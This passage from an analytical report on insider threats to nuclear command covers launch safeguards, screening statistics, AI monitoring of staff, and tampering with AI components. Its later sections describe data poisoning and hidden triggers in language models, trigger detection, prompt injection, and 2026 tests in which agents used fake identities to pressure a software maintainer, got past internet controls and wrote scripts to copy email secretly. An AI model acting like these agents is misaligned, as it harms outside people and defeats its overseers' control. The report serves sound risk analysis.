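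Even if Blair was right, no single officer could have launched a missile. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* describes the launch procedure in 1988. Two officers dialled in a code and turned their keys at the same moment, while another crew in a separate capsule did the same. An airborne command post could override the launch. If everyone knew the code, the main protection would have been the rule that two officers in each of two capsules had to take part.

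### What the two-person rule can't stop

The two-person rule protects against a single bad insider, even one with outside help, but not against two insiders working together. In RAND's sample, only 18 of the 62 crimes involved an insider acting alone, though many of the others involved outside accomplices. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford, Bunn said that many nuclear security systems assume a single insider. He cited research on large thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites, which more often involved several insiders than one.

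At the same event, Sagan described the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Two of her bodyguards conspired to get the same shift and shot her when they were alone with her. A two-person rule is therefore stronger if people cannot choose their partners and do not know far ahead whom they will work with.

Both people may be loyal and still receive a false order. In The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015), a veteran of the missile force on Okinawa recalls that crews there received a launch order by mistake during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a captain prevented the launch. The story rests on testimony given decades later. If it is true, a coded lock would have helped only if the mistaken order did not contain the code.

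### The reliability programme's removals and misses

The personnel reliability programme (PRP) grew out of screening that the American armed services introduced in the early 1960s, as more weapons went on alert. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collected the Pentagon's figures on removals from the programme between 1975 and 1990.

| Year | People in the PRP | Removed | Share |
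|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The yearly figures add up to 66,133 removals over the whole period. Drug abuse accounted for about 30% of them and unreliable mental, physical or character traits for 20%. Court-martials, criminal convictions and contempt for authority accounted for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for about 10% and negligence for 8%. Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy the military adopted in 1981.

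A low removal rate can mean that the staff are healthy or that supervisors overlook problems. The 1990 figure counts the people the programme found and removed over a year, some of whom had only shown a poor attitude. It does not measure how many unfit people stayed, so it does not support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time.

Two cases from the Bangor submarine base in Washington State give some idea of what the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) missed. About 1,000 people there held PRP certification. In July 1989 Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on a Trident submarine, murdered an elderly couple. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, who did the same job on another submarine, killed two crewmates, a shop clerk and then himself. Reviews had found no grounds for revoking either man's certification. Both belonged to the small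 group whose cooperation was needed to launch missiles, and the submarines then had no lock controlled from outside.

The murders are evidence of weak screening, but neither man is known to have tried to misuse a weapon. Abrams reports that the screening rules did not require a physician to examine every candidate, that a physician who did so might not know what job the candidate would do, and that there were no standard psychological tests. The Pentagon described the PRP as a peacetime programme that might be impractical in war.

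Some later problems, such as drug use, should be easy for the PRP to catch. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, Air Force investigators in 2014 found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy.

### Why colleagues don't report what they see

The Navy's reviews missed that Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin. His shipmates knew all this, but none of them told his superiors. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent insider incidents to human behaviour, such as delays in reporting a co-worker, rather than to weak automated monitoring.

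Bunn and Sagan attribute the silence partly to incentives. People do not want to get a friend into trouble, and the friend may find out who made the report. Bunn told the panel about a worker at Y-12, an American plant that processes highly enriched uranium, who reported a colleague for acting strangely. Managers suspended the colleague's access to the uranium for a couple of weeks. The colleague had rare skills, and the boss blamed the worker for putting the plant behind schedule by making the report. Bunn thought the worker would never report anyone again.

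Liking someone also makes it easier to explain away warning signs. Bruce Ivins was a US Army anthrax researcher whom investigators believe sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He had talked to colleagues about his mental health and frightened a co-worker, who reported him. Her boss suggested that she work in another part of the laboratory until Ivins retired. Others dismissed his behaviour as "Bruce being Bruce". Sagan adds that leaders tend to believe insider threats occur only in other organisations and to trust background checks too much, even though people can change after passing one.

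Organisations can also fail to act on reports about an insider. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Amy Zegart, who studied the case for Bunn and Sagan's later book, found that several people had reported his extremism and two had called him a ticking time bomb. The Army was short of psychiatrists and kept promoting him. It recorded warning signs only in local files, which it threw away when he moved to another base. Two FBI-led teams each thought the other was monitoring his emails to a terrorist leader, so nobody read the last sixteen.

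Something went badly wrong in all these cases, and investigators interpreted the warning signs after they knew the outcome. Many people drink too much, boast or quarrel with their boss and never hurt anyone. The cases show how organisations lose information, but not how well a given sign predicts violence or sabotage.

### Eighty years without an unauthorised launch

There is no publicly known case of an unauthorised nuclear launch in about 80 years. To see how much this proves, suppose that the chance of one is the same every year, p, and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without a launch is then (1 − p) to the power n. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound, and a simple approximation called the rule of three gives it:

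**Upper bound on the yearly risk ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without an event**

For 80 years this is 3.75% a year. A risk that high would mean about a 60% chance of at least one unauthorised launch in the next 25 years. The 3.75% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the real risk may be thousands of times lower. But the clean record alone is little help in distinguishing a fairly safe system from an extremely safe one.

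| True yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a launch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The yearly risk has almost certainly not been constant. There were no permissive action links (PALs) in the 1950s, and by the 1980s there were tens of thousands of weapons. If only the years since 1990 are a fair guide to present arrangements, the record is 36 years long and the upper bound on the yearly risk rises to about 8%. New nuclear states and new technology shorten the relevant record further, and a command system that adopts AI components starts with no relevant record at all.

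The public record may also be incomplete. A government could hide an attempt that a guard or lock had stopped, though nobody could easily hide a nuclear explosion. In 1990 Hoffman and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public record showed, insiders had not yet played a part in crimes against nuclear facilities. Wilkinson had bombed Koeberg more than seven years earlier, but his role did not become public until the 1990s.

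The better argument for a low risk is that a rogue officer in a missile silo would need a code and several accomplices. This argument is sound where those barriers are in place, but it also depends on how likely the accomplices are to cooperate, which nobody has measured.

### AI monitoring of staff

Employers already use software to look for insider threats. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* (2017), by INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and officials, describes text analytics that pick up subtle changes in employees' behaviour, so that managers can offer counselling before anyone leaks secrets or turns violent. Schouten mentions changes in language, such as talking more about oneself, as a possible warning sign. He also thinks the US government's insider-threat programme probably stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant, from carrying out a planned mass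 killing.

Software can flag warning signs that colleagues might not report because they want to protect a friend or fear an angry boss. It could also have kept Hasan's file together when he changed bases, although an ordinary database could have done the same. Edward Snowden, who copied huge numbers of secret files from the National Security Agency, worked at a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed software to detect unusual activity on its network. Bunn told the Stanford panel that Snowden had needed only very simple tools to download the files undetected.

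Saboteurs are so rare, however, that detecting them poses the same base-rate problem as missile warning. Suppose that software monitors the 66,510 people who were in the PRP in 1990, and that each year it detects 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and probably better than real software would achieve.

| What the software looks for | Real cases | Real cases flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
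|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saboteur, if there is one | 1 | 0.9 | 665 | 0.14% |
| Drink, drugs, distress and similar problems in 3% of staff | 1,995 | 1,796 | 645 | 74% |

If there is one saboteur a year, software that searches for saboteurs puts about 740 people under suspicion for every one who deserves it. If there is only one every ten years, the number is about 7,400. For half the flags to be right even with one saboteur a year, the software could wrongly flag only about one person in 74,000. Engineers would struggle to build or test such a system because they have so few real saboteurs to learn from. The same software is much more useful for finding common problems that call for a conversation or a period of leave. This use is close to what the PRP already does, and it does not require anyone to decide that a colleague is a traitor.

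False accusations could turn staff into insider threats. Bunn described a study of computer sabotage in which the attacks almost always followed a setback at work, such as a reprimand or a missed promotion. Hundreds of wrongly suspected people with access to nuclear weapons would have a real grievance. Staff might also hide their troubles from doctors and supervisors if they thought a program was scoring them.

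Supervisors would get used to false alerts. In 2012 three elderly protesters cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that held the highly enriched uranium. They set off alarms, but the guards had stopped taking alarms seriously because a badly installed detection system had been producing ten times as many false ones as before.

Software can also detect only what is in the data it receives. It might have detected Cooke copying documents if he had used a monitored computer, but it would have missed Drizpaul's gun and his boasts unless somebody had typed them into a report. It therefore cannot replace colleagues who speak up, and they may report even less if they assume that the software will catch any problem.

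The people who run the monitoring are also insiders. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer who spied for Moscow, could follow the bureau's search for a spy who turned out to be him. Snowden was a systems administrator whose job included looking for weaknesses in the network. Abrams believed that automated surveillance had helped shrink the PRP by reducing the need for guards, which matters because guards committed so many of the crimes at the guarded sites RAND studied. But replacing guards with software shifts some of their access to administrators, who may be able to change the records that would incriminate them.

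## Tampering with AI components, and AI systems that exceed their instructions

An administrator who can change security records may also be able to change the software that monitors staff or sorts missile tracks. If that software is an AI component, colleagues may find the change very hard to spot. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests have a good chance of revealing sabotage, but a subverted missile classifier might pass every test and fail only when the attacker chose.

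AI systems can act outside their instructions even when nobody has tampered with them. In 2026, AI agents did this in several tests. An agent is a language model that can use software tools and work through a long task with little supervision.

### Poisoned data, hidden triggers and suppliers

Poisoning means adding misleading examples to the data from which a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show when it appears in the input. Either can come from a compromised supplier, when an organisation buys or downloads a model, dataset or piece of software that someone has already altered.

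Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to make a language model write gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked in models of every size they tried, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

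In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. This result could be more relevant to armed forces, because developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate a contractor.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether a trigger planted early survives all the training that a commercial model normally goes through before release, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless credits their study with showing that such triggers survive later training. It also notes that the earlier studies measured what chatbots wrote, not what agents did.

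None of these experiments involved sensor data. A missile-warning classifier would be trained on military recordings and simulations, so a stranger could not poison it by posting text online, but someone who labels the recordings or writes the simulations could. A language model that drafts staff plans is more exposed because it has usually been trained on public text before any armed force receives it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that this text later helped users get around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and the effect was much simpler than making a model mislead a general.

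Adapting a commercial model to military work may not remove a trigger. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which altered models kept their hidden behaviour after developers adapted them to new tasks. Tampering could also affect a command system that contains no AI, if a compromised coding assistant helped write its software. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding assistant, which then adds subtle flaws to the programs it writes for banks, defence contractors and government agencies.

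IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme for several years to find hidden triggers in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. The first looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have other models to compare them with. The second works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that could be a trigger. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and nobody could be certain of having removed a trigger completely. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved security problem because they have so many possible inputs. A classifier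 that receives a few dozen measurements of a missile track should be much easier to check.

### False inputs

An adversary may be able to manipulate a component's inputs without altering the component. The Federation of American Scientists' memo on AI in NC3 warns of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a wrong classification, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a language model reads. A language model that summarised intercepted messages might follow an instruction in one of them. A track classifier doesn't read text, so an adversary would have to change the heat or radar signals it receives.

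Models also develop weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A missile classifier might similarly learn to rely on an incidental feature of its training data, and an adversary who discovered this could exploit it without an insider's help. Separate classifiers for heat and radar would also give some protection against this.

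Secrecy adds to the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that after a clandestine cyberattack a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. Both sides might then expect to win. Conversely, leaders who suspect tampering might dismiss a real warning.

### What conventional software already risks

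Much of this problem is old. Lin calls machine learning "just another way of programming" computers, and the nuclear enterprise already uses computers everywhere. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Stuxnet malware, which attacked a nuclear weapons programme, and Triton, which attacked industrial control systems. Neither relied on a poisoned model. Sandia's engineers saw a similar risk in coded switches as early as 1961. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, acknowledges that older machine-learning systems were already open to poisoning and hidden triggers, but argues that the newest models make the problem worse because they use more data, which is harder to inspect, and because many users depend on the same few suppliers.

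Banerjee and Aarne think tampering is harder to find in a model than in conventional software, because poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. The gap may be smaller than they think, since reviewers of large programs miss flaws too. A fair test would plant flaws in both a learned filter and the hand-written code it is meant to replace, and compare how many reviewers found in each. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that states are unlikely to put much effort into sabotaging AI until it becomes more important to weapons.

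### Agents that went beyond their tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the best-documented case. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network in July, running it 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

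In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions had caused real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that Anthropic's public response also pointed to the missing safeguards. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because an agent also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or attack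 real targets, and AISI does not know how far they treated the situation as fictional.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them.

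Earlier that month, agents in OpenAI's own tests had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), which summarises the company's August report. The agents then ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called their actions a by-product of trying to solve the tests, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training the model to resist prompt injection, a defence against false inputs, had contributed.

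The total number of incidents is disputed. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November and cited at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and no court has yet tested the claim.

None of these incidents involved a nuclear system. The agents had a difficult goal, many steps to pursue it, and tools that could affect other computers. A narrow classifier that scores missile tracks has no long task to complete and cannot contact anyone, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about how it would behave. They are more relevant to an agent that searches intelligence databases or assembles strike options, particularly if it can send messages or change files.

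Isolation would help, but its strength varies. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment, whereas OpenAI's got past the controls on theirs. Nuclear command may also become less isolated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and forces across the armed services and use AI to help make sense of the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. An attacker might use any of these connections to reach an AI component, and an agent might use them to reach something it was not supposed to touch. Lin considers a use of AI less risky if operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system and carry on without it.

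### An AI component compared with a human insider

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, with the human insiders described in British government security guidance. It says that some of the dangers may never materialise if AI agents have no motives. But the AISI incident shows that an agent can deceive people while working on the task its operators gave it, whether or not it has anything like a motive of its own. The paper also warns against treating the two kinds of insider separately, since an AI system and an employee might work together, knowingly or not, or an outsider might manipulate the AI.

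| | Human insider | AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, resentment, divided loyalties or distress | It needs none. An attacker may have trained the behaviour into it, or an agent may break rules to finish a task. |
| Bribery | Possible | Impossible directly, but an attacker can bribe the people who train, supply or update it |
| Screening | Background, health, finances and conduct | Training records and test results |
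| Detectability | Colleagues may notice a change but keep quiet | Engineers can record every output and repeat tests, but a hidden trigger may show no sign until someone uses it |
| Accountability | Courts and commanders can punish the person, and the prospect deters some people | Punishing software achieves nothing, and several organisations may share the blame |
| Scale | Usually one post or one site | Every place that has installed the same model |

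Tampering with a shared AI model can compromise every warning site that relies on it. Suppose that ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of employing a disloyal officer who could corrupt their data. The chance that at least one site is compromised is about 10%, but the chance that all ten are is practically zero. If the sites instead rely on one shared model with a 1% chance of hidden tampering, both chances are 1%. The shared model makes it less likely that any site is compromised but far more likely that they all are. *SoK* calls this common-mode exposure. An adversary who wanted to hide an attack would need to blind many sensors at once, so a shared model would be an attractive target. Buying different models for satellites and radars would reduce the danger, but less so if the models make the same errors.

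Problems are in one respect easier to detect in an AI component than in an officer, because engineers can run a copy of the component on the same data thousands of times and examine every output. They can also enforce limits on it more consistently. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) cites a source who says banks are treating their agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. The banks also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach.

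### What could take the place of the reliability programme

The PRP's questions about debts, drinking and mental health do not apply to software, so an armed force would need other evidence that it can trust a component.

Provenance records list where the data, code and model came from and who changed them. They could show that a contractor had replaced a set of labelled tracks the week before training. But data from a source that everyone trusted can be poisoned even if its record is complete. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that modern AI relies on. A classifier trained only on the government's own recordings would need a much shorter record.

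Testing finds common errors much more reliably than rare triggers. The Space Force's early trial of its missile filter used about 100,000 tracks. If a trigger appeared in one ordinary track in a billion, a trial of that size would have roughly a one in 10,000 chance of including it, and an attacker would have reason to choose an even rarer one. Searching for triggers directly, as the IARPA teams did, is therefore more useful than adding random tests, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no trigger.

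Freezing a version stops anyone from changing the component after approval, and operators can check the installed file against the approved one. It also preserves any trigger already there. Souly and colleagues' experiment suggests that further clean training can weaken a trigger, so an update might remove one that could stay at full strength in a frozen model. Updates give an attacker another opportunity, but a warning system that is never updated won't learn to recognise new missiles.

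Software can be monitored while it runs, much as the PRP continuously supervises staff. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this because it may never be possible to be certain that a model is free of tampering. Monitoring would have to be fast, because a president deciding whether to launch under attack would have only minutes. By contrast, AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and OpenAI detected unusual activity six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. A monitor could block an agent from sending an unauthorised message within minutes, but it might not be able to tell whether a missile warning was false without separate sensor data.

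Independent reviewers could look for problems that a supplier had missed or had reason not to look for. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated team or certification body to attack models before anyone installs them in critical systems. Access is the main difficulty with commercial models. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has agreed to let outside researchers examine its internal systems, but that one group, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material on security or commercial grounds. Few people have expertise in both AI and nuclear operations. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams calls for fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. She writes that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced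 AI. A government that built its own small classifier could give reviewers the training data, the code and the model, but it would still need people with the clearances and skills to examine them.

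## Deliberate self-destruction and automatic retaliation

Deterrence and most security measures assume that people want to live. Nobody who had stopped caring about survival is publicly known to have used a nuclear weapon, but some such people have come close enough to one to worry governments.

### Sculthorpe and Bangor

In 1958 an armed American sergeant locked himself in a building at Sculthorpe, an air base in the east of England, and threatened to kill himself. A few days later the British air minister told Parliament that the man had surrendered after about eight hours and that nobody was hurt. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister added that no single person could set off a nuclear explosion, and that one person probably could not even get into a building where nuclear weapons were stored.

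The American version came out four years later. Realtime 1960s' *Defense Department Orders Precautions*, which retells the news of 28 November 1962, reports that the sergeant maintained nuclear weapons and had threatened to fire at one. An official said that at worst the bomb's conventional explosive would have gone off. In Hansard (1962), Prime Minister Harold Macmillan insisted that the building had held some explosive but no atomic bomb or fissionable material, and that the sergeant had threatened only himself. Michael Foot, an opposition member, replied that the American statements contradicted this on almost every point.

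Both governments may have been partly right. The United States then stored the fissile cores of many bombs separately, so an American official might have called a bomb without its core a nuclear weapon when Macmillan would not. The two governments still disagreed about what the sergeant had threatened to do.

The Pentagon confirmed the Sculthorpe incident as it ordered stricter screening of people who handle nuclear weapons. That timing suggests a connection, but the incident was probably one of several reasons for the order, which came four years later, when many more weapons were on alert.

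The four violent cases that Abrams collected from the Bangor submarine base happened between January 1989 and January 1990. In two of them, the submarine technicians Metcalf and Drizpaul committed murder, and Drizpaul then killed himself. In the earliest case, Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, killed himself while guarding the base's weapons facility. He had been behaving strangely for weeks, had talked about suicide and had claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Any report of this would have ended his certification under the personnel reliability programme (PRP), but none reached the people who could have removed him.

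In the fourth case, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk for killing two people. He had held a command at Bangor but was leading a reserve unit in Oregon by then, so the cases are less of a cluster than they first appear. Abrams also chose the base because of these events, so they aren't evidence of how common such violence was elsewhere.

Suicide is common enough that a large nuclear workforce will always include some people at risk. Around 1990, about 12 in every 100,000 Americans killed themselves each year. At that rate, about eight of the 66,510 people then in the PRP would have killed themselves each year. Screening should have lowered the number, while the large share of young men would have raised it. Very few suicidal people want to harm anyone else, and the public record contains no case of a suicidal custodian trying to launch a weapon. The closest case is Sculthorpe, where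 it is uncertain whether the sergeant made any threat involving a bomb.

### Pilots and missile crews

The nearest available comparison is pilots who use their aircraft to kill themselves, and researchers have counted how often this happens. The best-known case is Germanwings Flight 9525, which crashed on 24 March 2015 with 150 people aboard. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Statement on Germanwings Accident Report* (2016) quotes the official finding of a "deliberate and planned action" by the co-pilot while he was alone in the cockpit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines need new rules on mental health, Germanwings inquiry says* recounts that the captain had gone to the lavatory and came back to a locked door.

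The door that kept the captain out was designed to stop hijackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that pilots could lock and that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. According to the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, American experts judged the safety risks of stronger doors to be small compared with the danger of hijackers.

Selection and medical checks had not stopped the co-pilot either. In 2008 the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training, after tests and interviews that could include psychologists. Later medical examinations depended heavily on what pilots chose to disclose, and disclosure could be expensive. Trainees typically borrowed to pay their share of the training costs, about 60,000 euros, and a pilot who lost his licence in the first five years received a single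 payment of 58,799 euros from the company's insurance. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly, and that German rules did not make clear when a doctor should put public safety ahead of confidentiality.

Other countries handle this differently. Canadian doctors must report a pilot whose condition is likely to endanger flight. Australia lets pilots with well-managed depression keep flying under certain conditions, which gives them less reason to hide it. A reliability programme for nuclear staff has to make the same choice, because people will be tempted to conceal any condition that leads to automatic removal.

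Such crashes are rare. Lewis and Johnson's *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the United States, 1993-2002* counted 16 suicides among 3,648 fatal accidents. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides*, by Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues (2014), counted 24 among 7,244 fatal accidents (0.33%) in the United States from 1993 to 2012, which implies only eight in the second decade. *Unfit to fly*, by the American pilots' association AOPA, attributes almost two dozen fatal accidents in the past 15 years to mental health, which may be a wider category. All these figures are probably somewhat low, since investigators need good evidence before they call a crash deliberate.

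The risk per person, unlike the share of accidents, depends on the number of pilots. The United States had roughly 600,000 licensed pilots in those years, so 24 cases in two decades is about one a year for every 500,000 pilots. If the PRP's 66,510 members had been as willing and able to misuse their equipment, there would have been about one case every seven or eight years. But they were less able to, because a pilot alone at the controls can act without anyone's help.

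| Barrier | Airliner in 2015 | American ICBM crew |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | One pilot could be alone while the other took a break | Two officers on duty, though one may sleep |
| Reach of one person | Full control of the aircraft | One of the two keys that an officer must turn at the same moment as a colleague |
| Cooperation from elsewhere | None needed | A second crew in another capsule |
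| Code from higher authority | None | Required to unlock the missiles, unless the crew already knows it |
| Chance for others to intervene | Very little once the door is locked | Other capsules and an airborne command post can override the launch |

Within days of the crash, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, a version of the two-person rule. The ICBM crew's other barriers matter more than this rule, because a second person in the room can be asleep, frightened or overpowered, while a second crew several miles away is much harder to coerce. These barriers protect against an unauthorised launch, but they do much less to stop a suicidal guard or technician from damaging a weapon or a radar. None of them applies to the leader who gives the order.

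### Leaders who accept ruin

On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies on German soil, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of every military, industrial, transport and supply installation in Germany that the enemy might use. The population would have needed many of them to survive the following winter. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler said that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too, and that there was no need to preserve even what its people needed for basic survival.

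Speer worked to block the order by urging generals, regional party leaders and factory managers to ignore it. On 30 March he persuaded Hitler to sign new instructions that put Speer's ministry in charge and let it disable factories temporarily instead of destroying them. Much of what Hitler had condemned survived. Speer told this story while on trial for his life and retold it in bestselling memoirs, so he had good reason to exaggerate his part. However, both decrees still exist, and many local officials and managers had their own reasons to save their bridges and factories.

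In October 1962, Fidel Castro expected an American invasion of Cuba, and on the night of 26 October he dictated a letter to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that this would be the moment to remove the danger for good, however terrible the solution. Khrushchev answered on 30 October that Castro had proposed a first nuclear strike, which would have started a world war in which Cuba would have suffered most. Castro denied asking for a surprise attack. He wrote that he had meant a response to an invasion, and that Cubans had known they would be annihilated in a nuclear war.

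Castro believed he was about to lose his country anyway and wanted to destroy his enemy as well, so he was not suicidal in the ordinary sense. But Khrushchev, not Castro, had authority over the Soviet weapons in Cuba, and Khrushchev wanted to live.

Deterrence theory usually assumes that leaders want to survive, but a simple calculation shows that what they expect to happen if they hold back matters just as much. Let W be the value a leader places on a successful attack, R the value of ruin through retaliation, S the value of not attacking and p the chance that retaliation follows. The threat deters if S is greater than p × R + (1 − p) × W, which gives:

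**Retaliation deters if p > (W − S) ÷ (W − R)**

Suppose a leader considering an attack scores success at 100, an ordinary peace at 50 and ruin at −900. A 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter him. If he is losing a war and scores defeat at −850, the threshold rises to 95%, even though he still scores ruin at −900. If he thinks defeat is as bad as ruin, as Hitler apparently did by March 1945, even certain retaliation won't deter him.

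Deterrence is least reliable against a leader who is already losing, whatever his state of mind, so a rival has good reason to leave him an acceptable way out. Illness or drink can also make deterrence less reliable by distorting a leader's judgment of what is at stake.

### Subordinates who refuse

Hitler's order failed largely because the people who had to carry it out expected to live in Germany after the war. Subordinates have far less opportunity to obstruct a nuclear order. The demolitions required thousands of separate acts over several weeks, so everyone who stalled saved something. Missile crews have minutes, and a single crew that obeys may be enough to start a nuclear war. If ten crews receive an order, each can launch without the others, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is one in 1,024.

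Refusal is therefore much more effective near the leader, where one person may be able to stop the order before it reaches any crew. American rules give no one a veto at that point, because the President has sole authority. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates asked all nuclear states to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. The second person would add little protection if the leader could choose someone who shared his despair, or dismiss anyone who objected.

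If an enemy believed that American crews would not fire after an attack, the threat of retaliation would be weaker. Commanders select and train crews to make refusal unlikely, but the same training makes crews less likely to stop a leader who has given up on survival.

Replacing the crew with software would remove the danger of a suicidal crew member. It would also remove a safeguard, because a program has no family or wish to survive the war that could lead it to refuse an order. Language models decline some requests, but only because developers have trained them to, and a government that wanted a dependable launch system would treat any refusal as a fault to correct. Engineers could add conditions under which the software must not fire, such as a disagreement between heat and radar sensors. But they would have to anticipate those conditions, whereas Speer and the factory managers could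 judge an order that nobody had planned for.

### Perimeter

The best-documented step towards automatic retaliation is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. Soviet planners feared an attack that would kill the leadership and cut its links to the missile forces before anyone could order a response. The published accounts agree on roughly this sequence:

1. Someone in authority activates the system, presumably in a crisis.
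2. Sensors look for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the political and military leadership.
4. If it cannot, it assumes that the leaders are dead and passes launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew can launch special command rockets, which transmit launch orders to the ICBMs in their silos as they fly.

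*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the second to fourth steps, and the National Security Archive describes the bunker and the rockets. Both call the system semi-automatic because people have to act at the end. Soviet leaders reportedly considered and rejected a version without a crew.

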